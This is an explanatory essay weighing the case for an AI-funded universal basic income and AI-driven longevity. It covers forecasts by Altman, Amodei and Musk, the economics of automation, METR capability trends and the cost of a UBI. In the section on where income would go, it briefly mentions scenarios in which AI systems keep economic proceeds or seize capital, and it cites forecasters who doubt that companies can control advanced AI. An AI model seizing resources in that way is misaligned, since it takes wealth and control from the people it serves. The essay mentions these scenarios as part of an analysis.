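# AI utopia: the arguments for and against universal basic income paid for by AI and a cure for ageing

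## What the utopian case claims

"AI utopia" is a loose name for a future in which artificial intelligence and robots do most of the work people are now paid to do, everyone lives on an income drawn from what the machines produce, and medicine has brought ageing under control. The hope that machines will free people from toil is much older than computers. Its present form comes largely from people who build AI: Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei, head of its rival Anthropic; and Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX.

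All three have something to sell, so their confidence alone is weak evidence. Amodei raised this problem himself in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, explaining that he usually kept quiet about the benefits of AI partly because a company that talks them up can sound like a propagandist.

### The argument in five premises

None of these men wrote the case out as numbered steps, but it comes apart into five premises fairly easily:

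1. AI and robots will do most valuable work.
2. Most things people need will then become plentiful.
3. Everyone will get a share.
4. AI-driven medicine will bring ageing under control.
5. People with income, health and free time would live well.

If all of these premises are true, people can expect long, comfortable and good lives without having to work for them. The conclusion fails if any one premise is false, though some failures are worse than others. If machines take over the work while land or energy stays scarce, many people will lose their wages, and prices will not fall far enough to make up for it. If goods become plentiful but a small group of owners keeps the proceeds, a country could be enormously rich while most of its people are poor. A failure of the medical premise would do less harm, because a world with a basic income but no cure for ageing might still be much better than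 this one. If people without jobs turn out to be miserable, they will not have good lives even with the income and the extra decades.

Either the medical or the economic half of the case could also come true without the other. AI might produce treatments for ageing while most people still go to work, or it might replace office workers long before anyone understands why cells age.

A long argument can be doubtful even when each step is plausible. Someone who gives each of five premises a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the figure drops to 33 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

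Critics of the utopian case often have little in common because they dispute different parts of it. Economists tend to doubt that AI will bring plenty, arguing that whatever machines cannot produce will limit the rest of the economy. Political scientists ask why the owners of the machines would share the wealth. Biologists doubt that ageing can be cured so quickly. Some philosophers and psychologists would object even if the rest of the plan worked, because they think people need to be needed.

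### Keynes's forecast

The best-known precursor of the utopian case is *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, a lecture by the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) from the start of the Great Depression. It expanded a talk he had first given in 1928. Keynes told his audience to look past the slump and predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high.

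Keynes's forecast of fourfold to eightfold growth over a century was less bold than it sounds, since it requires only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. His conclusion was more daring. If there were no important wars and no important increase in population, he thought the struggle for subsistence, which he called the economic problem, might be solved or nearly solved by about 2030. People could share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, and he thought they would want that much work to feel content. He warned that there would be "technological unemployment" on the way, as people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it, but he expected this to be temporary.

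Keynes was right about income, even though conditions were worse than he had allowed for. Output per head in Britain and the United States rose more than fourfold, while the world went through another world war and its population roughly quadrupled. But he was wrong about leisure, since full-time workers in both countries still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls that prediction "far off the mark".

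A century of growth delivered much of the plenty, but people kept working. Two explanations matter for the AI version. One is that the labour machines saved went into new jobs, so each wave of automation changed work without ending it. An optimist about AI can answer that a sufficiently capable machine would do the new jobs too, which no loom or tractor could. Keynes had already given the other explanation in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), where he separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He expected absolute needs to be satisfied eventually but admitted that relative needs might never be.

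Keynes was also far less cheerful about the result than his reputation suggests. He thought of the age of leisure "with dread", wondered whether it would cause a general nervous breakdown, and believed that most of the idle rich of his day had already failed at living a life of leisure. He said almost nothing about how to share the proceeds. He listed four things that would set the pace of progress: population control, the avoidance of war and civil strife, a willingness to leave scientific matters to science, and the rate of saving. None of these is a way to divide the proceeds, and he assumed that larger and larger groups of people would simply cease to be in need.

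### Altman's plan for sharing

In "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman (2021) argued that labour is the main cost at many stages of production, so once capable AI "joins the workforce", the price of many kinds of labour will fall toward zero and goods will become cheaper too. In his example, robots use solar power to build a house from materials found on the site, so it costs little more than renting the robots, and that rent also falls once robots make robots. He asked readers to imagine the price of everything from housing to education halving every two years for decades. At that rate, prices would fall about a thousandfold in twenty years.

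Altman's house example assumes that the buyer already owns the land, so it leaves out one of the things that make homes expensive. He expected land to rise in value because nobody can make more of it.

Altman wrote that power would shift from labour to capital and that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed. Economists divide national income into a labour share, which goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits, and a capital share, which goes to owners as profits, interest and rent. If machines do the work, income that used to be wages goes to whoever owns the machines.

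His remedy was an "American Equity Fund". Companies above a certain size would give the fund 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5 per cent of the land's value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment in shares and dollars. Altman started from $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land, assumed that each would double in ten years, and subtracted 15 per cent because the tax itself would lower prices. A 2.5 per cent levy on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or roughly $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults.

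At present prices, $13,500 is not a large sum, but Altman argued that it would buy much more if goods became cheap, and that faster growth could make the payment larger. His plan therefore depends heavily on his forecast of abundance. If rents and medical bills don't fall, the dividend is a modest supplement. OpenAI returned to the theme in an April 2026 policy paper. According to Angelo (2026), the paper compared the present moment to the New Deal.

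### Amodei's guesses

Amodei makes the most careful version of the case, and he goes much further than Altman on medicine. Altman imagined AI doctors that diagnose illness better than any human, and Amodei expects AI to find new cures as well. His argument depends on what he calls "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and robots. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed, on separate problems or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

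Amodei set aside the question of when such a system would arrive and asked what might happen in the five to ten years afterwards if everything went right. He called his answers guesses. The boldest is that biology could make fifty to a hundred years of progress in that time, perhaps enough to double the human lifespan.

He is less confident about the economy. He argued that people would stay useful for a while. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, the person who does the other 10 per cent becomes more productive, and that part of the job grows. He expected this to end once AI became cheap and good at nearly everything. The present economic arrangement would then stop making sense, and he suspected that a universal basic income would be only a small part of whatever replaced it. In January 2026 he published a sequel about the dangers, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a warning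 that governments and technology companies underestimate what could go wrong.

### Musk's universal high income

Musk makes the biggest promises with the least explanation. He has used the phrase "universal high income" since at least 2023, when he told the British prime minister Rishi Sunak that AI would bring this instead of a basic income (Hilotin, *Elon Musk*, 2026). At Davos in January 2026 he went further and called AI and robotics the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living (Fortune, 2026).

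Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) quotes an April post in which Musk called federal cheques the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He said there would be no inflation because output would grow far faster than the money supply. When other users asked how everyone could afford luxuries, he replied that anyone who wanted a penthouse could have one. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* reports that he wrote output would be "several orders of magnitude" above today's. Each order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so if "several" means three, Musk was forecasting a thousandfold rise, which would take more than three centuries at the fastest growth in Keynes's range.

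The reasoning about inflation is sound but incomplete. Prices rise when spending outruns the supply of things to buy, so a large increase in goods could keep large cheques from raising prices. But the goods have to arrive at least as fast as the money, and they have to be goods that people want to buy. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Karl Widerquist (2026), a scholar of basic income, granted that Musk's prediction was possible but still called it "wishful thinking".

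In July, Musk told *The Economist* that the Treasury should "issue people checks" if AI removes most of the need for human labour. Barrington (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* that he gave no amount, eligibility rules, source of funds or timetable. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Musk had also guessed that money will eventually "stop being relevant". His proposal is consistent with that guess only if the cheques are temporary.

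On 29 September 2026, Musk repeated the promise outside the West Wing, beside President Trump. He told reporters that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he gets himself. When a reporter called out that this would not hold for people without a job, Musk replied that jobs have always changed, and gave the example of the buildings full of clerks who once worked out bank interest by hand (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*).

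Musk's reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If jobs only change, people will go on earning wages and few of them will need a universal income. If machines end up doing nearly everything, the clerks are a poor guide, because they had other work to go to. Musk may mean that jobs will change for some years before machines do nearly everything. Hilotin reads him as expecting strong demand for human labour during the transition.

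The reporter also had a point about access, since a country can have a great deal of medicine and still leave many people without it. According to the figures Stanciuc gives, Americans spent $14,775 each on health care in 2024, almost twice the average in comparable rich countries, and they live about 3.7 years less. About 26.7 million of them had no health insurance at any time in 2025.

### What counts as a universal basic income

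The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity, defines basic income by five features in *About basic income*. The payment is in cash, so people choose what to spend it on. It comes at regular intervals, it goes to individuals and not households, everyone gets it, and nobody has to pass a means test or show willingness to work.

Torry (2024) stresses in *Basic Income* that the list does not include the size of the payment. Mongolia paid its citizens about $7 a month in 2010, rising to $17, and Iran began paying $40 to $45 a month in 2011. *Exploring Universal Basic Income*, a World Bank volume by Gentilini, Grosh and colleagues, counts these as the only two national schemes that have met the full definition. Musk's universal high income would also meet it if everyone received regular cash payments. Altman's fund comes close, but it leaves out children and pays partly in shares,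 which makes it partly a form of universal basic capital, a scheme that gives people income-earning assets instead of or alongside cash.

People often confuse two similar policies with UBI. A guaranteed minimum income pays only people whose income falls below a threshold. A negative income tax pays the full grant to someone with no earnings and gradually reduces it as earnings rise, until the grant reaches zero and ordinary tax begins. Widerquist explains that under a UBI, the grant stays the same as earnings rise and the person pays more tax instead.

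Suppose the grant is $12,000, the tax rate is 50 per cent and a person earns $10,000. Under a UBI, she receives $12,000 and pays $5,000 in tax, so she gains $7,000. Under a negative income tax, she receives $7,000 and pays nothing, so she gains the same amount. A minimum income that tops people up to $12,000 gives her only $2,000, which leaves her with the same income she would have without the job.

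All three schemes pay $12,000 to a person with no earnings. Economists argue about how the schemes differ, mostly over whether a payment discourages work. Those differences matter a great deal while most adults have jobs, but much less in the world the utopians describe. That world would need a different source of funding, because a tax on wages raises little when few people earn wages. This is why Altman wanted to tax companies and land.

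### Possible, likely or desirable

Much of the disagreement about AI utopia comes from people answering different questions: whether it is possible, whether it is likely, and whether it is desirable. It is possible if physics, biology and economics allow at least one route to it. How likely it is also depends on what companies, voters and governments choose to do. Whether it is desirable depends on what makes a life good, which forecasts cannot settle.

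Amodei called his picture plausible if everything goes right, but wrote that he did not know whether it was realistic and accepted that some people would not want it. Musk made a much stronger claim at the White House, where he called abundance the "most likely outcome" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance*). The story of the bank clerks is not enough to support that claim. It shows that people have found new work before, but not who will own the robots or how anyone will pay for the cheques. Keynes thought abundance likely but was unsure whether people would be happy with it.

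Whether people would live well without paid work may depend on which measure of well-being a reader cares about. Researchers use at least two. Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of how their life is going, usually from 0 to 10. Meaning, or purpose, is the sense that one's life matters or is directed at something worthwhile, which surveys measure separately. Someone with a secure income and no job could report high life satisfaction but little meaning. Amodei expects people to still find meaning after paid work ends, because he thinks it comes mostly from other people.

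## Abundance through automated labour

Machines could take over most valuable work without creating abundance. A country could automate almost every office and still have expensive rent, nursing and electricity. Abundance depends heavily on the work that machines cannot do, even if there is little of it.

### What abundance means

A good becomes abundant when the labour and resources needed to produce one more unit fall by a large factor, say ten or more. For example, a copy of an album once required vinyl, a pressing plant, a lorry and a shop, but a digital copy requires almost nothing.

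The end of scarcity is a much stronger claim than abundance. Economists call something scarce if using it for one purpose means giving up another. Listeners with access to every song ever recorded still have to choose what to play, because their time is limited. Electricity could fall to a tenth of its present cost and stay scarce if demand from homes, factories and data centres exceeded what the grid could carry. Musk came close to promising the end of scarcity when he said that anyone who wanted a penthouse could have one. The utopian case requires only abundance, which Altman forecast when he predicted steadily falling prices.

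### How the remaining human work limits output

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in Mozart's day. Musicians' wages have still risen, because otherwise musicians would leave for better-paid jobs, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. This effect, called cost disease, means that goods whose production is hard to automate take a growing share of spending as other goods get cheaper.

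How far cost disease holds back an economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If it is above one, people buy so much more of whatever has become cheaper that they spend a larger share of their money on it. If it is below one, they cannot switch as easily, and the scarce input limits output. If it is exactly one, spending shares stay the same. Robert Solow's original growth model assumed an elasticity of one, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), so in that model every gain in productivity raises wages and leaves the division of income between labour and capital unchanged.

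Suppose machines do half of all tasks and people do the other half. The machines' productivity is x, the people's stays at 1, and the elasticity is 0.5. Then:

output = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5)

When x is 1, output is 1. When x is 100, the machines' term shrinks to 0.005 and output is 1/0.505, or 1.98. Making the machines a hundred times more productive does not quite double output, and even infinitely productive machines could not raise it above 2.

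Contrary to what most people would guess, income shifts towards the people doing the half that is not automated. If each half earns according to what it adds to output, its share of income is its own term divided by the sum of both terms. The automated half's share falls from 50 per cent to 0.005/0.505, or about 1 per cent. The people doing the other half receive the remaining 99 per cent of a total that has almost doubled, so their combined income nearly quadruples, from 0.5 to 1.96.

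The same hundredfold improvement has very different effects at other elasticities:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when x rises from 1 to 100 | Automated half's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 91% |

In the last row, workers keep only 9 per cent of income, but 9 per cent of 30 is still more than five times what they started with. Wages can therefore rise while labour's share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a fuller model, in which more AI lowers labour's share once the elasticity between labour and AI exceeds 1, but lowers wages only once it exceeds about 3. Nobody knows the elasticity in the real economy. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the evidence is contested and the elasticity may not be stable.

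Optimists can reply that elasticities tend to rise over time, because people look for alternatives to whatever is expensive. For example, few people who want to hear a quartet today hire one, because a recording is good enough.

The amount of work left to people also matters. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can rise at most tenfold if people still do a tenth of all tasks, and at most a hundredfold if they do a hundredth. If machines can do every task, both terms in the formula shrink and output becomes 1/(0.5/x + 0.5/x), which equals x, so a hundredfold improvement in the machines raises output a hundredfold. With x at 100, automating the last 1 per cent of tasks would double output, from about 50 to 100.

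### Where the income would go

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models who would earn what as AI improves. In the model, output requires both physical capital, such as machines, buildings, computer chips and robots, and instructions telling that capital what to do, which people and AI can both supply. Neither input can replace the other, because robots are useless without control and programs need hardware to run on. The scenarios differ in how well AI can replace people.

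If AI remains a tool that people must operate, the limited supply of human thinking constrains growth. The share of income going to the owners of AI rises at first but later shrinks toward zero, for the same reason that the automated half earned so little in the calculation above. Workers and the owners of physical capital end up dividing income in stable proportions.

Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone and people move into the rest. Output rises much further than it would if AI were only a tool, but human labour still eventually limits it. The long-run division of income is the same as before, with AI's share tending to zero. Growiec and colleagues expect people whose essential tasks AI cannot do to earn high wages, and people whose whole job AI can do to earn only what it costs to have the AI do it.

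Partial automation is a problem for the utopian case. The tasks that still need human workers stop goods from becoming plentiful, but they also keep average wages up. Many people would therefore still have to work, and would need a universal income much less.

Under full automation, no essential task needs a person, so labour's share of income falls toward zero and the share of physical capital rises toward 100 per cent. The share going to AI software also falls toward zero, though it may soar first. Software owners can copy a program onto as much hardware as exists, so hardware becomes the scarce input. Growth speeds up, limited by the supply of chips and robots rather than people. The companies with the best models might keep a larger share than this implies, since Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave monopoly power out of their framework.

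If nearly all income comes from capital, income becomes about as unequal as capital ownership. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Growiec and colleagues put the American coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They also describe scenarios in which AI systems keep the proceeds or seize the capital, and people's plans for dividing the income would then hardly matter.

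These long-run limits follow from an assumed elasticity in each scenario, so they cannot show which scenario will happen or whether partial automation could last for generations. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models partial automation as a temporary stage. Machines become able to do more tasks as data accumulates, and if the returns to extra data do not diminish too quickly, they eventually take over every task, which outweighs cost disease. But this could take a very long time, and the argument assumes that machines can learn any task from data.

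Physical work is the most likely exception. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to build a machine that plays good chess than one that moves and grasps as well as a small child. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats some physical tasks as bottlenecks, meaning that output can grow without limit only if the amount of each such task, or the value of one more unit of it, does too. If computing power is limited, people can keep these jobs because automating them costs too much. If it is unlimited, people keep them only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate.

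That second condition is hard to believe, since human bodies are physical objects that already do these tasks. The argument from cost is better. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Marinescu thinks AI is unlikely to automate most jobs in the medium run, because employers cannot automate in-person work cost-effectively. She expects many people to move from intellectual to physical jobs, often after long unemployment and for lower pay.

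### Two very different growth estimates

Estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by a factor of several hundred. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, produced one of the lowest. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect profitably within the decade, about 4.6 per cent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14 per cent.

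The method works well for small changes. Its inputs now look too low, because he relied on studies of the chatbots available around 2023. But even if AI affected ten times as many tasks, the calculation would give a gain of less than 7 per cent over the decade, which is useful but far short of utopia.

At the other extreme, some models produce explosive growth, which Tom Davidson defined in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) as growth of more than 30 per cent a year. At that rate, world output doubles in under three years. The growth comes from machines that make more machines. Suppose a stock of robots, chips and factories produces goods worth 40 per cent of its own value each year, after the cost of repairs, and its owners spend three quarters of that on new machines. The stock then grows by 30 per cent a year, and output grows with it. If AI also does the research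 that makes each machine more productive, growth keeps speeding up.

Nothing like this happens today, because new machines need people to run and repair them, and the number of people grows slowly. Acemoglu's calculation leaves people with about 95 per cent of all tasks, while the explosive models assume that no essential task needs a person. If even one does, human labour eventually limits growth again. Even without that limit, mines, power stations and chip factories would take years to build. The 40 per cent return in the example is also an invented figure.

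Growiec and colleagues describe AI's economic effects so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They blame slow adoption and the time companies need to reorganise, and note that productivity often dips before it rises when a new technology arrives. A persistent bottleneck would produce similar figures at this stage, so the weak figures are not yet strong evidence for either side.

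### How much work AI can already do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It calls this the model's time horizon and measures it in hours of skilled human work. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the longest horizon would grow about tenfold in another year, to nearly seven working weeks.

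METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. After analysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, concluded that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

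A bigger worry is that these tasks have answers a computer can check. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where correctness is easy to establish. Models did less well when METR tried tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the recent speed-up mostly in programming and mathematics.

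OpenAI released figures on its staff's use of AI agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents finish without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's internal figures with METR's trend at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. He calculated that the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, while OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter.

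Part of that gap comes from comparing OpenAI's tools with the best model from any company. When Naam compared the figures model by model, the ratio fell to 33. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, an objection he also discusses, but a factor of 33 is still too large to ignore. An employer who needs work to be right four times out of five gets much less from these systems than the headline horizon implies.

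Tests on paid work outside AI laboratories show lower success but very fast progress. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each on average. An agent must complete the whole project to the standard a client would expect from a professional.

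In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026 the record had reached 16.1 per cent, according to scores reproduced in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, its maker announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months is strong evidence that the low score of 2025 was not a lasting limit. But a score of 41.3 per cent on this index does not mean that AI can do 41.3 per cent of jobs. The projects are self-contained, whereas most jobs involve colleagues, changing instructions and responsibility for the result, and many involve physical work. Somebody also has to find out which projects the agent got wrong, and checking a 25-hour project takes time.

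### When AI might do the rest

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. But they think companies are not on track to control such systems, and they call for a pause.

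Naam thinks such forecasts are badly wrong, because figures from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI can complete in real research are far shorter than forecasters assume. He wants forecasters to base their forecasts on records of real use instead of benchmarks.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They changed their minds in November, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If AI speeds up the work of improving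 AI, each improvement can make the next one come faster, and forecasts that leave this out will predict dates that are too late.

The forecast relies heavily on one report, which is a particular concern because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of the AI Futures Project's model put the chance of so large an AI-driven speed-up by November below 4 per cent. A forecast that moves this far on one piece of news could move back. The group's past predictions have been decent but somewhat early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

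The evidence suggests that automating most desk work within a few years is a serious possibility, but not one to count on. The forecast for white-collar work also leaves out manual jobs. Even if it came true, builders, nurses and electricians could still be in demand long afterwards, and their work has a large effect on what a house or a hospital stay costs.

### Which goods could become cheap

Goods differ in how much of their cost is labour that a machine could replace. The order below runs from the goods automation could cheapen most to those it could cheapen least. It is a rough judgement about what capable AI and robots could do.

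| Good | What automation could make cheap | What would stay scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Writing, testing and maintaining it | Computing power and electricity |
| Food | Harvesting, processing, delivery and cooking | Farmland, water and fertiliser |
| Energy | Making, installing and repairing equipment | Sites, metals and grid capacity |
| Housing | Construction, repairs and paperwork | Permits and land in places people want to live |
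| Care | Records, monitoring and heavy lifting | Human company, for those who want it |
| Land | Almost nothing | The land itself |

Software could become cheap even without robots. Everything below it in the table depends to some extent on machines that can work in fields, on building sites or in people's homes. Energy also affects the other rows, because it is needed to make fertiliser, cement and chips. Sunlight and wind cost nothing, but data centres would compete with everyone else for the electricity.

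The price of land limits how much automated labour can reduce the price of housing. If land makes up 40 per cent of the price of a home, free construction would cut the price by 60 per cent. That would be a huge improvement for most families, but far less than Altman's thousandfold reduction. If the land then rose in value by half, as buyers with more money competed for the same streets, the saving would shrink to 40 per cent.

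The effect of automation on the price of care is harder to predict. Someone who wants a clean bed and the right medicine at the right time may be happy with a good robot, and that kind of care could become cheap. But an hour of human company takes an hour of a person's time, whatever the technology. The price of care therefore depends partly on how much of it people come to accept from robots, which nobody can know before the robots exist.

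Automation does least to make land more abundant, although taller buildings and faster transport would help. The best locations are also positional goods, which have value partly because other people cannot have them. If everything else became cheap, a household might pay almost nothing for software and electricity and spend most of its income on rent.

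## Whether AI could pay for a universal basic income

Even a household that gets its software and electricity for almost nothing needs money for rent, and if machines have replaced workers, that money cannot come from wages. The third premise of the utopian case, that everyone will get a share, therefore depends partly on whether a government could raise enough money to pay everyone. That depends on how much the payments would cost, how much income AI produces, and how much of that income the government can tax.

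### What $12,000 a year would cost

The United States has about 342 million residents, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $4.1 trillion. American GDP was running at about $33 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*. The payments would equal 12.4 per cent of GDP and raise federal spending by more than half.

A UBI could replace some existing programmes, but this would save less than people often assume. Food stamps, cash aid for poor elderly and disabled people, and the two main tax credits for families together cost roughly $350 billion a year. Deducting the grant from the benefits of Social Security's 70 million or so recipients would save up to $800 billion, but most pensioners would then gain nothing from the UBI. A $12,000 grant could hardly replace health programmes, since health care already costs $14,775 per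 American.

| Version of the $12,000 payment | Yearly cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Every resident | $4.1 trillion | 12.4% |
| Adults only | $3.2 trillion | 9.8% |
| Every resident, replacing food stamps, cash aid and family tax credits | $3.75 trillion | 11.4% |
| The same, also deducting the grant from Social Security | $2.95 trillion | 9% |

These figures overstate how much money would be redistributed, because most taxpayers would get much of their tax back as the grant. Suppose a flat tax of 12.4 per cent on all income paid for the grant, and taxable income equalled GDP. Someone with an income of $60,000 would pay $7,440, receive $12,000 and come out $4,560 ahead. Only households with more than about $96,500 per person, counting children, would lose money. Actual tax bases are much narrower than GDP, so the rate would have to be higher.

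If most people lose their wages, the people who own the machines would have to pay for nearly all of the grant.

### What AI companies earn now

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate, according to the company filing reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If the government took all of that revenue, leaving nothing to cover the company's costs, and divided it equally among Americans, each would get about $199 a year.

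Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so it had no operating profit to tax. The quarter before, it made an operating profit of $974 million, equivalent to about $11 a year per American.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in one quarter to 47 per cent in the next. At the slower pace, revenue would still pass $4.1 trillion a year in under three years, but corporate tax would raise only a small fraction of that. The company reports an operating margin of 15 per cent, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, a company with that margin would pay about three cents on each dollar of revenue. Raising $4.1 trillion that way would require revenue of $130 trillion, about four times American GDP.

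Still, AI developers' profits are only part of the economic gains from AI. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which will be revenue for chip makers, builders and power companies. The people and companies who use its models also gain from lower prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

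Economy-wide profits are a better measure, though they include profits unrelated to AI. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), American corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, at annual rates. If the government had taken the whole increase, it could have paid for about a seventh of the UBI. AI cannot fund a basic income today, and the serious argument is about a much more automated economy.

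### Nayebi's threshold

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to be before taxes on it could fund a UBI. He starts from a standard growth model in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest. To this he adds a number, γ (gamma), for how productive AI makes the automated tasks. Automation before AI has a γ of 1. Rearranged slightly, his formula for the lowest γ that would fund the payment is:

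γ* = (1/α) × [b / (Θ × (1 − c))]^σ × (A × κ)^(1 − σ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Cost of the payment as a share of GDP | 0.11 |
| Θ | Share of AI capital income that the public receives, through taxes or ownership | 0.145 |
| c | Share of AI capital income spent on computing, energy, safety and compliance | 0.60 |
| α | Share of tasks that machines can do | 0.42 |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.66 |
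| κ | Value of all capital divided by yearly output | about 3.3 |
| A | General productivity, unrelated to AI | about 1.07 |

The 11 per cent is the cost of giving every adult $12,000, as a share of 2024 GDP. With these values the three factors in the formula are 2.38, 1.53 and 1.53, so AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. Different assumptions about the cost of running AI give results from 4.8 to 7.6.

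If the public received a third of AI capital income instead of 14.5 per cent, the threshold would fall to 3.2. Each further rise in the public share would lower the threshold by a smaller amount. Nayebi concludes that a government could get most of the benefit without nationalising AI companies.

Nayebi offers the model as a stress test and does not forecast when AI will reach the threshold. He assumes that AI creates no new jobs, and he uses the UBI only as a benchmark, so the same sum could pay for tax credits or public services. γ measures economic productivity, and Nayebi warns that the length of tasks AI can complete is only an early sign of it. That length is doubling every few months, but this does not show that a sixfold improvement in γ is close.

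### An income share above 100 per cent

In the budget behind the formula, the payment equals the public's share of AI capital income multiplied by that income, with the payment and the income both measured as shares of GDP. If the public receives 15 per cent of AI capital income, a payment of 11 per cent of GDP requires that income, after costs, to be 73 per cent of GDP. If the public receives 33 per cent, the same payment requires AI capital income of 33 per cent of GDP. For comparison, the owners of all American capital, including every building, machine and patent, now receive roughly 40 per cent of national income.

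Nayebi also deducts 60 per cent of AI capital income as costs. With a public share of 14.5 per cent, AI capital income before costs would then have to be 0.11 / (0.145 × 0.4), or 190 per cent of GDP, which is impossible because capital income is part of GDP. The same fraction appears in square brackets in the formula, so the central estimate of 5.6 depends on an impossible value. Even if costs were 50 per cent, the lowest in his range, the required income would be 152 per cent of GDP.

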